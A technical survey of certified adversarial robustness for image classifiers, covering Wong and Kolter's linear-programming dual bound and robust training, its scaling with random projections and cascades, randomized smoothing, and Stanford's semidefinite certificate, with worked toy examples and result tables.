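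Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 3,136 and 1,568 ReLUs, and a fully connected layer of 100. For the second layer, the input term requires 784 × 1,568 numbers, or about 1.2 million, for a single image. If every neuron in the first layer were unstable, the other term would require another 4.9 million. Stable neurons add nothing to this second total, so certifying a network takes less computation as training makes more of its neurons stable.

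An independent experiment in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) is consistent with this. The experimenters trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 100 passes through the data with the ordinary loss, then for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's robust loss, and saved the network after each pass. When they tried to certify the saved networks at epsilon 0.1, they ran out of memory on every network saved before pass 32 of the robust training. At epsilon 0.2 and 0.3, where more neurons would be unstable, they could not compute any certificates. The Carnegie Mellon group later used random projections to reduce the computing resources needed.

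### Turning the bound into a loss

Wong and Kolter minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low bound guarantees that the worst-case loss is also low. Adversarial training instead minimizes the loss at the worst input that an attack finds.

To get this upper bound, they compute J for every wrong class. If J_j is the bound for class j, then −J_j is the largest lead that class j could have over the correct class. They form a pessimistic set of outputs, with 0 for the correct class and −J_j for each wrong class, and put it into the loss function in place of the real outputs. Their Theorem 2 is that

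max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ≤ L(−J, y),

where f is the network, y the correct class and L the loss.

The theorem requires that adding the same number to every output leaves the loss unchanged, and that raising a wrong class's output or lowering the correct one's never reduces it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets both conditions. For any allowed δ, the proof starts by subtracting the correct class's output from all the outputs, which does not change the loss. The correct class then has output 0, and every wrong class j has output at most −J_j. Raising the wrong classes' outputs to −J_j cannot reduce the loss.

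For cross-entropy, the right-hand side is log(1 + Σ exp(−J_j)), summed over the wrong classes. It falls towards zero as all the J_j become large and positive, so lowering the loss by gradient descent strengthens the certificates. The pessimistic outputs combine the separate worst cases for each wrong class, although an attacker can choose only one δ. This makes the loss somewhat too high but does not weaken the certificates, which have to rule out each wrong class separately.

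Training is otherwise unchanged. Locus Lab repeats its 12-point example, training a network of the same shape on the new loss. After 2,000 steps, the network classifies all 12 points correctly, but two still lack a certificate. By step 3,500, all 12 have one, and every square lies on the correct side of the boundary.

### Recognizing possible attacks

Calculating certified error requires the correct labels of the test images. A deployed classifier receives unlabeled images, some of which may already be adversarial. Wong and Kolter show that the same bound can screen these images.

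When the network assigns an incoming image x to class ŷ, the system computes J for every other class, treating ŷ as correct. If all the values are positive, the network assigns ŷ to every image within epsilon of x. If an attacker produced x by changing an original image by at most epsilon, that original is also within epsilon of x, so the network would have assigned it to ŷ too, and the attack did not change the classification. If any value is zero or negative, the system flags x as possibly adversarial.

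This is why the detector misses no successful attack within the epsilon ball, though it may miss attacks that make larger changes. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter's robust network misclassifies 1.80% of the clean test images and has a certified error of 5.82%, so 4.02% of the images are correctly classified but lack a certificate. The detector would raise false alarms on all of these and on some or all of the misclassified images, for a total of between 4.02% and 5.82% of clean images. With an ordinarily trained network whose certified error is 100%, it would flag every image that the network classifies correctly, so the detector is useful only after robust training.

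### The experiments

Wong and Kolter trained networks on MNIST and three other data sets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), HAR (smartphone sensor data used to recognize a person's activity), and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each, they compared a network trained on the ordinary loss with one trained on the robust loss.

| Data set | Epsilon | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
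|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

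The strongest result is on MNIST, where no attack that changes each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range can push the test error above 5.82%. The robust training adds fewer than one mistake per hundred clean images. It took about five hours on one graphics processor.

The other image results are much less impressive. On Fashion-MNIST, the robust network makes more than twice as many mistakes on clean images as the ordinary one, which is a serious drawback for anyone who does not expect to be attacked. On SVHN, the certified error is around 40% even when the attacker is limited to changing each pixel value by less than three of its 256 levels. Wong and Kolter give the exact figure as 40.67% in their table but 42.09% in their text.

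The true worst-case error lies between the error under PGD and the certified error. The gap between these two is less than half a percentage point for the robust HAR network and almost seven points for SVHN. An exact solver can find the true value. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each unstable neuron a variable that must be either 0 or 1. Letting this variable take fractional values turns their formulation into the triangle relaxation. For an MNIST network of the same design, trained with the Carnegie Mellon method at epsilon 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. This is much closer to the 4.11% that PGD reached than to the certified 5.82%, so most of the gap on MNIST seems to come from the looseness of the certificate.

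Exact verification was also quick on this network. Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per image on average, and their solver did not have to branch for at least half of the images. Training the network for a fast, incomplete certificate had made exact verification easy too. A user who can wait a few seconds per image therefore has little reason to accept the looser bound on a network like this one, although training the network still requires the fast bound.

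### Why the bound fails without the training

The ordinary MNIST network has a certified error of 100% partly because it is not robust. PGD fools it on 81.68% of the test images, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 18.32%. Certified error falls to 5.82% for the robust network both because that network is harder to attack and because the bound is tighter on it.

Networks that resist attacks but were not trained on a bound are a better test of tightness. In their later paper, Raghunathan and colleagues note that networks trained against PGD withstand known attacks on MNIST, but that earlier relaxations had certified them only for small changes, such as epsilon 0.05. Locus Lab calls its own relaxation far too loose to be useful on typical networks trained on real data.

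The formula for J explains much of this. Each unstable neuron with a positive multiplier lowers the bound, and a network with thousands of ReLUs can have many such neurons. These reductions also compound with depth, because loose ranges in early layers make the triangles in later layers taller. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent either effect, because its loss depends only on the network's behavior at the training inputs.

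A small change to the toy network shows how the robust loss counteracts them. If both hidden neurons have a bias of −t, with t between 0 and 2, then z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − t) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − t). The true maximum of z1 + z2 is 2 − t, and the dual bound is 1.5 × (2 − t). As t rises from 0 to 2, the true maximum falls from 2 to 0 and the bound falls from 3 to 0, so the gap closes. At t = 2 both neurons are stable and the bound is exact. Increasing t therefore helps more when training to lower the bound than when training to lower the true maximum.

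By then, however, both neurons are off everywhere in the square, and the network gives the same output for every point in it. A real network needs some neurons to switch on and off between inputs of different classes, and pressure to keep neurons stable near every training input limits how it can do so. This probably accounts for part of the extra clean error on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. The training also tailors the network to one relaxation. Locus Lab reports that neither the Carnegie Mellon bound nor the Stanford team's semidefinite bound proves anything about the network trained on the other.

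## Scaling the Carnegie Mellon method to larger networks

The MNIST network that Wong and Kolter certified has 4,804 ReLUs, and they estimate that training it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Most of this computation goes into finding the ranges for the hidden neurons, which requires one pass through the network for each input coordinate and another for each unstable neuron. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, while a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 classes, has about 150,000 at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. Wong and Kolter call their method "completely infeasible" for ImageNet and suggest random projections as one way to scale it up.

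In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Metzen and colleagues took up that suggestion. They also extended the bound to more kinds of network and combined several networks into one classifier.

### A dual for each layer

The first paper's derivation assumes a single chain of alternating linear layers and ReLUs. Many modern networks, including residual networks (ResNets), also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it to the output of a later one.

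Wong and colleagues therefore derive the dual one layer at a time. Their tool is the conjugate of a function f,

f*(y) = max over x of { x·y − f(x) },

which is the furthest that the linear function x·y rises above f. An upper bound on a layer's conjugate supplies a rule for passing the vector ν backwards through the layer and a penalty h to subtract from the final bound. If ν_in is the vector that reaches the input, the margin is at least

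J = −ν_in·x − ε‖ν_in‖₁ − Σ h,

where the sum runs over the layers. For linear layers and ReLUs, the rules and penalties are those already in the first paper's bound.

A skip connection in the original network becomes a skip connection in the dual network, running in the opposite direction. Where two paths meet, their vectors add. Suppose a skip connection changes the toy network's output to z1 + z2 − x1, whose true maximum over the square is 1. The hidden neurons pass (1, 0) back to the input, as before, and the skip connection passes (−1, 0). These cancel, leaving only the two ReLU penalties of 1 each, so the upper bound is 2. Bounding the two paths separately would give a looser bound of 3 + 1 = 4.

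With a rule for every type of layer, software can assemble the bound for a whole network automatically, much as it computes gradients. Wong and colleagues give a rule for batch normalization, a common layer that shifts and rescales each neuron's values. They found that batch normalization can speed up training but loosens the bound, because it centres the ReLUs' inputs near zero, where a ReLU is most likely to be unstable.

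### What the random projections estimate

The passes for each input coordinate are needed only for ‖ν_in‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ν_in.

Wong and colleagues estimate this sum with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. If the entries of a vector R are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then ν_in·R has the same distribution as ‖ν_in‖₁ times a standard Cauchy number. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number has a median of 1, so the median of |ν_in·R| over r random vectors estimates ‖ν_in‖₁ and takes only r passes to compute.

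The ReLU penalties need one more step. Since l_j is negative for an unstable neuron,

l_j·max(ν_j, 0) = ½( −|l_j·ν_j| + l_j·ν_j ).

One pass gives the exact sum of the second parts. The first parts add up to another ℓ1 norm, which the same method can estimate. For a fixed r, the computation grows linearly with the size of the network instead of quadratically. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at just over 50,000 hidden units, while the projections handled 4.2 million in under a second.

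The estimate is not a certificate, because a norm estimate that is too low makes the bound too optimistic. In the original toy network, the two norms are 1 for the input term and 2 for the ReLU penalties. If the random draws gave 0.4 and 0.8, the supposed upper bound on z1 + z2 would be 0.4 + ½(0.8 + 2) = 1.8, which is below the true maximum of 2. Errors this large are not unusual with few projections. With r projections, the standard error of the median is roughly π/(2√r) times the true norm, or about 50% for ten projections and 22% for 50.

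Wong and colleagues therefore use the median only in training, where gradient descent works fairly well despite the noise. Their small MNIST network has a certified error of 4.99% after training with 50 projections and 4.48% after training with the exact bound. They note that the bound can be computed exactly for evaluation, because testing does not need the memory that gradients take up in training. They describe every certified error they report as an upper bound on the error under any allowed attack, which is correct only if they used the exact bound for evaluation.

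They also offer a substitute for networks on which even one exact evaluation takes too much computation. It replaces the median with a geometric mean, whose probability of being a large underestimate has a known limit. For the MNIST network, a certificate depends on 6,572 estimated norms. All of them will be valid upper bounds with 99% probability if each is computed by making ten estimates from 200 projections apiece, taking the largest, and increasing it by 28%. This requires 2,000 random vectors, whereas computing the input term exactly requires only 784 passes, so for this term the substitute saves work only on larger images.

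### Cascades

The robust loss penalizes large weights, and the penalty grows with epsilon. Wong and colleagues report that this penalty often drives many of a network's weights to exactly zero, so much of a large network goes unused. To address this, they train a cascade of networks: they train one network, remove the training examples it certifies, train a second on the rest, and so on. A new input goes to each network in turn until one certifies its own answer, which the cascade returns.

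This rule can certify an input even when an allowed perturbation would change the cascade's answer. Suppose the input is a single number, epsilon is 0.1, and the first network answers A below 1 and B above it. At 0.85 it certifies A. An attacker moves the input to 0.95, where the first network still answers A but cannot certify it because the boundary is 0.05 away. The input passes to the second network, which was not trained on examples like 0.85 and may well certify B. If it does, the attacker has changed the cascade's answer even though the first network's certificate at 0.85 was valid. The certified errors that Wong and colleagues report for cascades therefore do not bound a cascade's error under attack, and the figures for single networks are the ones to rely on.

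### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

| Data set | Epsilon | Network (hidden units) | Clean error | Certified error | Cascade, clean error | Cascade, reported certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | small (4,804) | 1.37% | 4.99% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | large (28,064) | 1.08% | 3.67% | 3.18% | 3.42% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | small (4,804) | 14.87% | 43.10% | 33.64% | 33.64% |
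| MNIST | 0.3 | large (28,064) | 12.61% | 45.66% | 35.24% | 41.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | small (6,244) | 38.91% | 52.75% | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | large (62,464) | 31.28% | 46.59% | 36.08% | 38.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | ResNet (107,496) | 31.72% | 46.11% | 35.93% | 36.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | small (6,244) | 72.24% | 79.25% | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | large (62,464) | 80.56% | 83.43% | 79.14% | 79.24% |
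| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | ResNet (107,496) | 71.33% | 78.22% | 70.77% | 70.95% |

On MNIST at epsilon 0.1, the large network lowers the certified error from the first paper's 5.82% to 3.67%. Size accounts for less than half of this drop. The small network has the same design as the one in the first paper but reaches 4.48% with exact training, so a change in the training must also have helped.

The gain on CIFAR-10 is bigger. At epsilon 2/255, the best earlier certified error was 80%, from DeepMind's dual method, and the ResNet reaches 46.11%. But the ResNet has 17 times as many hidden units as the small network, and its certified error is less than seven percentage points lower. At the two larger values of epsilon, the large network has a higher certified error than the small one, which fits the explanation that the penalty leaves much of a network unused. Training the ResNet for the full 60 passes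 through the data takes about 28 hours.

Training for certificates greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Ordinary ResNets misclassify fewer than one CIFAR-10 image in ten, while the certified ResNet trained for epsilon 2/255 misclassifies almost a third. At 8/255, the certified ResNet misclassifies 71% of unaltered images. Wong and colleagues cite an error of 53% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under attack at the same epsilon, so anyone who trusts known attacks to measure robustness would do better with that uncertified network. Training on interval bounds later needed less computation and, at the larger values of epsilon, gave more accurate networks.

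Wong and colleagues acknowledge the irony of a paper about scaling that stops at CIFAR-10. ImageNet remained out of reach.

### Randomized smoothing

Kolter's group reached ImageNet the following year by abandoning convex relaxation. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify x, g repeatedly adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate and runs f on the result, then returns the class that f outputs most often.

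A small change to x shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote only slightly. Suppose f returns class A on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier with that share would lose the most votes when the cloud shifts by δ. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes for A after the shift is

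Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

so g returns A everywhere within Euclidean distance R of x. The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design. Lecuyer and colleagues had already obtained a guarantee of this kind from the theory of differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had improved it. The new radius is the largest that anyone can prove from the vote shares alone.

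No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, it can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. A larger σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize, so f has to be trained on noisy images.

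On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 test images at radius 0.5, using a classifier with a clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 1 they certified 37%, with a clean accuracy of 57%. A change of Euclidean size 1 could alter one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by eight levels each.

This group's background in optimization doesn't fully explain how it arrived at its certificates, because the proof for smoothing comes from statistics and involves neither a convex problem nor a dual. As in its earlier work, though, the group was willing to change the classifier until a proof was easy.

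### Comparing the two guarantees

The dual bound certifies the network itself, with no chance of error apart from rounding. Smoothing is not strictly sound, because it certifies the network's majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and each certificate may be false with probability up to 0.001. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, one should therefore allow for about ten false certificates.

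The other difference, which the toy network shows, is that the theorem guarantees the vote among noisy copies, not the network's output at each point. Call an input safe if z1 + z2 is at most 3, and let f report whether an input is safe. With σ = 0.5, about 99.86% of the noisy copies of (0, 0) are safe. The theorem then gives a radius of almost 1.5, and 100,000 samples would typically certify about 1.46. The corners of the square are 1.41 from its centre, so the vote is "safe" at every point of the square. This does not prove that z1 + z2 stays below 3 there, as the linear-programming bound does. If the network had a tiny region near the centre where the sum jumped to 10, the noise would rarely land in it and the vote would hardly change.

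Training with the dual method takes a lot of computation, whereas a smoothed classifier trains almost like an ordinary network but is slow to use. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 noisy copies of the image, which takes 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but with so few copies the classifier abstained on 12% of the images.

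Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing, for Euclidean changes to CIFAR-10 images, with the largest network that Wong and colleagues had released, a small ResNet. Smoothing certified more images with the same architecture at all but the smallest radii, and with a 110-layer network at every radius.

The order reverses for the ℓ∞ cube. On CIFAR-10, a cube with epsilon 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43. The next larger radius reported for the smoothed classifiers is 0.5, where they certified at most 43% of images. The ResNet trained on the dual bound certified 54% over the cube. At epsilon 8/255, the ball needs a radius of 1.74. Smoothing certified only 14% even at the smaller radius of 1.5, while the ResNet certified 22% over the cube. On ImageNet, the largest cube inside a ball of radius 0.5 lets each pixel value change by only about a third of 1/255.

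### Smoothing since 2019

Later work removed the need to train the classifier on noise. Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and others put a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an existing classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on this approach for ImageNet, using an off-the-shelf diffusion model and a pretrained classifier with 88.6% accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, methods without a denoiser lose certified accuracy faster than methods with one as the radius grows.

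Smoothing is no longer the only method that works on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, also from Carnegie Mellon, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) design networks whose output never changes by more than the input does, measured in Euclidean distance. The margin then gives a certificate without sampling. Their largest network, with about two billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1 and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Both are well below what Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 for a far smaller network, so a guarantee that holds with certainty still requires giving up a lot of accuracy at this scale.

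Sampling also still takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the certified radius in one pass, instead of evaluating the original on thousands of noisy inputs. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists repeated evaluation as a possible obstacle for large networks. It also warns against smoothing when the output must match the original model's, as in simulations of physical systems.

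## Stanford's first semidefinite certificate, for networks with one hidden layer

Wong and Kolter's linear-programming bound requires a new calculation for every image. At ICLR 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues presented a certificate that instead solves one semidefinite program for each pair of classes and reuses the solutions for every image. It works only for networks with one hidden layer and relies on three successive approximations.

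### From the margin to the steepest gradient

Let f(x) be the amount by which a wrong class outscores the correct one at input x. A certificate has to show that f stays below zero throughout the epsilon ball. Apart from a constant,

f(x) = v·ReLU(Wx + b),

where W and b are the weights and biases of the hidden neurons, and v is the wrong class's output weights minus the correct class's.

Raghunathan and colleagues bound f by its steepest slope, as Hein and Andriushchenko did. An attacker who moves every coordinate by at most ε can raise f by at most

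ε · max ‖∇f(y)‖₁,

where y ranges over the ball. Adding this to f(x) gives an upper bound on f after any allowed change.

In the toy network, f is z1 + z2, which is 0 at the centre of the square. Its gradient is (2, 0) when both neurons are on, (1, 1) or (1, −1) when one is on, and (0, 0) when both are off. The largest ℓ1 norm of these gradients is 2, so the bound is 2, which is also the true maximum of f on the square.

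### Treating the slopes as free

Finding the steepest gradient in the ball still requires searching over combinations of on and off neurons. Let s_j be the slope of neuron j, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient is then Bs, where B is the transpose of W with each column multiplied by the matching entry of v. Raghunathan and colleagues let every s_j take any value from 0 to 1, even if no input in the ball produces those slopes.

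The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the largest value of its dot product with a vector a whose entries lie between −1 and 1. With d inputs and m hidden neurons, the gradient's norm is therefore at most

max { a·Bs : a in [−1, 1]^d, s in [0, 1]^m }.

This is a quadratic program because its objective contains products of unknowns. For the toy network, the objective is a1(s1 + s2) + a2(s1 − s2), and its maximum is again 2.

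The program is still hard to solve. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) proved in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* that it is MAXSNP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can approximate it to arbitrary accuracy unless P = NP.

### From signs to vectors

If we write each slope as s_j = (1 + r_j)/2, the objective becomes ½·a·B(1 + r), where 1 is a vector of ones and every unknown now lies between −1 and 1. The objective is linear in each unknown when the others are fixed, so some maximum has every unknown at −1 or 1. We therefore only have to choose signs, as in MAX-CUT, where each vertex's sign represents which of two groups it belongs to.

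Goemans and Williamson's relaxation of MAX-CUT replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product of two signs with the dot product of their vectors. The dot products form a symmetric matrix P with ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, and every such matrix comes from some set of unit vectors. Maximizing over these matrices is a semidefinite program. Raghunathan and colleagues use it to obtain

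f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) · max { ⟨M, P⟩ : P ⪰ 0, every P_kk ≤ 1 }.

Here P ⪰ 0 means that P has no negative eigenvalues, and ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of M and P. M holds the coefficients from B. It has one row for the constant 1, one for each entry of a and one for each entry of r.

For the toy network, with a unit vector e in place of the constant 1, the objective is

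½ [ a1·(2e + r1 + r2) + a2·(r1 − r2) ].

If r1 and r2 are signs, they are either equal or opposite, so one of r1 + r2 and r1 − r2 is always zero and the maximum is 2. Unit vectors don't have to be equal or opposite. If r1 and r2 are at 45 degrees on either side of e, then r1 + r2 and r1 − r2 both have length √2, and the best choice of a1 and a2 gives ½(2 + √2 + √2) = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is above the true maximum of 2 but well below the linear program's 3.

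Gradient bounds that take less computation are looser. Raghunathan and colleagues compare their bound with two that use only the overall size of the weights. On the toy network, the bound based on the spectral norm of W is 2.83, and the one based on the Frobenius norm is 4, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

### Where the precision goes

The biased version of the toy network, in which both hidden neurons have a bias of −t, separates the three losses.

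| Upper bound on z1 + z2 | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steepest gradient in the square | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Quadratic program with free slopes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Linear program | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

At t = 1, the function is flat around the centre and rises only towards the right-hand side of the square. The gradient bound applies the steepest slope to the whole distance, so it gives 2 instead of 1. At t = 2.5, both neurons are off everywhere in the square, so the gradient there is zero, but the quadratic program still allows both to be on. The semidefinite program adds another 0.41 in every column.

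Wang and colleagues proved a limit on that last loss. The semidefinite program's maximum is at most Grothendieck's constant, which is below 1.783, times the quadratic program's maximum. They remark that Raghunathan and colleagues had treated the relaxation as a heuristic. The other two losses have no such limit, as shown in the last column of the table, where a true maximum of 0 becomes a bound of 2. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the hardness of approximating a network's maximum within any factor.

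Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the certificate loses most by bounding the gradient over all inputs, when it needs a bound only over one small ball. For an MNIST network with 16 hidden neurons, they solved the quadratic program exactly by trying every on/off combination and got 175.24. The semidefinite program gave 185.18, only 6% more. The steepest gradient they found at 200,000 random inputs was also 175.24, so in this network some actual input attains the worst combination of slopes, and treating the slopes as free did not loosen the bound over all inputs. But that input may be far from the ball being certified.

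### One calculation for every input

The entries of the matrix M depend only on the weights, not on the input x, ε or the biases of the hidden neurons, because the free slopes remove any reference to where the input lies. The program therefore has to be solved only once for each pair of classes, and the answer can be reused for every input and ε. MNIST's ten classes give 45 pairs rather than 90, because exchanging the two classes in a pair flips the sign of v and leaves the maximum unchanged. Raghunathan and colleagues took about ten minutes to solve each program, or around eight hours for a whole network.

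After that, certifying an image takes a single pass through the network. If the correct class leads by 3 and the bound on the gradient is 20, the wrong class cannot overtake it for any ε below 0.15. Wong and Kolter's bound takes more computation per image, but it can be tighter when neurons stay on or off around that image. In the table, Wong and Kolter's bound falls to zero as t grows, while the semidefinite bound stays the same.

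### The eigenvalue dual

Eight hours per network is far too slow for training, which changes the weights thousands of times. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore use the program's dual instead of solving the program itself.

Let D = d + m + 1 be the number of rows of M, and choose any D numbers c_k. For every allowed matrix P,

⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ c_k·P_kk ≤ D·λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(c_k, 0),

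where diag(c) is the matrix with c on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. The first term on the right holds because P has no negative eigenvalues and its diagonal adds up to at most D. The second holds because each P_kk lies between 0 and 1. Every choice of c therefore gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives exactly the value of the semidefinite program.

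For the original toy network, D is 5. If every c_k is 0, the largest eigenvalue is √6, and the bound on z1 + z2 is 5√6/4, or about 3.06. The best choice is c = (2, 2 + √2, √2, √2, √2), where the entries correspond to the constant, a1, a2, r1 and r2, in that order. This makes the largest eigenvalue 0, so the bound is a quarter of the sum of the c_k, which is (4 + 4√2)/4 = 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

### Training the multipliers with the weights

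The multipliers c_k may take any values, so gradient descent can adjust them along with the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues minimize the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty for each pair of classes, equal to the dual bound times a constant. Each training step changes the weights to lower both the loss and the bound, and changes the multipliers to tighten the bound for the current weights. Because the bound is valid for any multipliers, the network has a certificate at every point in training. After training, this certificate was very close to the one they got by solving the semidefinite programs in full.

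The penalty depends only on the weights, whereas Wong and Kolter's robust loss depends on the worst case around each training image. Raghunathan and colleagues call their penalty an adaptive regularizer, meaning it serves the same purpose as a standard penalty on large weights but adjusts to the network during training.

Computing the gradient of the largest eigenvalue requires only one eigenvector. If u is the unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue, the derivative with respect to entry M_kl is u_k·u_l. The Lanczos algorithm finds u by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix, which has 1,285 rows for MNIST and 500 hidden neurons. Computing 45 eigenvectors per step, one for each pair of classes, would still be slow, so at each step Raghunathan and colleagues pick one class at random and update only the nine pairs that contain it. They also found that some pairs had larger margins than others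 and so determined the worst case more often. Penalizing these pairs more heavily lowered both the certified error and the error under PGD.

Lanczos can return a value slightly below the true largest eigenvalue, which would make a certificate too optimistic. This does little harm in training but matters more in a reported bound. A later paper on semidefinite certificates, *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), uses Lanczos during optimization and an exact eigenvalue calculation for every final bound.

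Raghunathan and colleagues considered exact solvers such as Reluplex, but objected that training with one would require a separate search at every gradient step. This gave them a practical reason to accept an incomplete method. They also used an argument from formal verification to support their convex-optimization method. Verifying an arbitrary program is impossible in general, but programmers can write programs that are easy to verify, and it may likewise be possible to train networks that are easy to certify.

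### Why the method stops at one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the gradient is linear in the slopes, and multiplying it by the signs gives a quadratic. With more layers, the gradient contains products of slopes from different layers. As Wang and colleagues note, bounding its norm then means maximizing a polynomial of high degree, and Goemans and Williamson's relaxation no longer applies directly. The Stanford team's second semidefinite relaxation handles deeper networks by constraining the neurons' values instead of the gradient.

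Other researchers continued to bound the gradient. Fazlyab and colleagues' LipSDP (2019) uses a semidefinite program to bound how fast the output of a network of any depth can change, measured in Euclidean distance. Wang and colleagues showed that, for one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of a relaxation like Stanford's. They also built a version for deeper networks and ℓ∞ input changes. On an eight-layer network, it gave a bound of 8,327, while the steepest gradient they found by sampling was 1,131. Sampling gives only a lower bound, so the true gap may be smaller, but the measured gap is much wider than for one hidden layer.

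Computation remains an obstacle. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that LipSDP scales badly to the deep, wide networks people use in practice. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes one remedy, EP-LipSDP, which resembles the 2018 dual. It recasts LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem so that gradient-type methods can solve it with far less memory and without loosening the best bound.

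### Results on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST. It misclassifies 4.2% of the unaltered test images, and the certificate shows that no attack with epsilon 0.1 can raise the error above 35%. The PGD attack raised the error to 15%.

They also trained four other networks of the same shape: one with the ordinary loss, two with standard penalties on weight size, and one with adversarial training. PGD caused an error rate above 35% on each of the two penalized networks, while 35% is the most that any attack can cause on the certified one. The semidefinite bound is therefore a much better guide for training than penalties on weight size.

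The adversarially trained network was the most robust in practice, with an error of 11% under PGD, but its certified error was far higher. The semidefinite bound was too loose to establish much about a network that seemed robust but hadn't been trained with that bound.

Wong and Kolter's convolutional network has a certified error of 5.82% at the same epsilon, far below 35%. Part of the difference comes from the architecture, since their method allows several layers. The network they trained for the Stanford team is a fairer comparison because it also has one hidden layer of 500 neurons.

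### Each bound on the other's network

Raghunathan and colleagues then applied both bounds, and PGD, to both networks at epsilon 0.1.

| Network | Error under PGD | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound certifies many test images on its own network but almost none on the other, even though PGD rarely succeeds there. This gap can't be explained just by PGD being a weak attack, because each bound fails on many images that the other certifies. On the first network, the semidefinite bound proves that at least 65% of the test images are safe, while the linear-programming bound certifies only 1%. The linear-programming bound therefore fails on at least 64% of the images even though they are provably robust.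 On the second network, the semidefinite bound misses at least 67% of the images, all of which the linear program certifies.

Raghunathan and colleagues explain this in their second paper. The linear program is tight when the ReLUs do not switch on or off within the ball. For a typical image, about 20% of the hidden neurons switch in the network trained on the linear program, and 75% switch in the network trained on the semidefinite bound. The semidefinite penalty does not encourage neurons to stay stable, because M contains neither inputs nor biases. The semidefinite bound, in turn, can be loose on networks trained with the linear program, because it limits the gradient over the entire input space. Wong and Kolter's training requires a small gradient only near the images, which it can achieve by keeping neurons off there, and the gradient may be steep elsewhere. In the toy network with t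 = 2.5, an extreme case, the linear program gives the exact answer, 0, while the semidefinite bound is 2.41.

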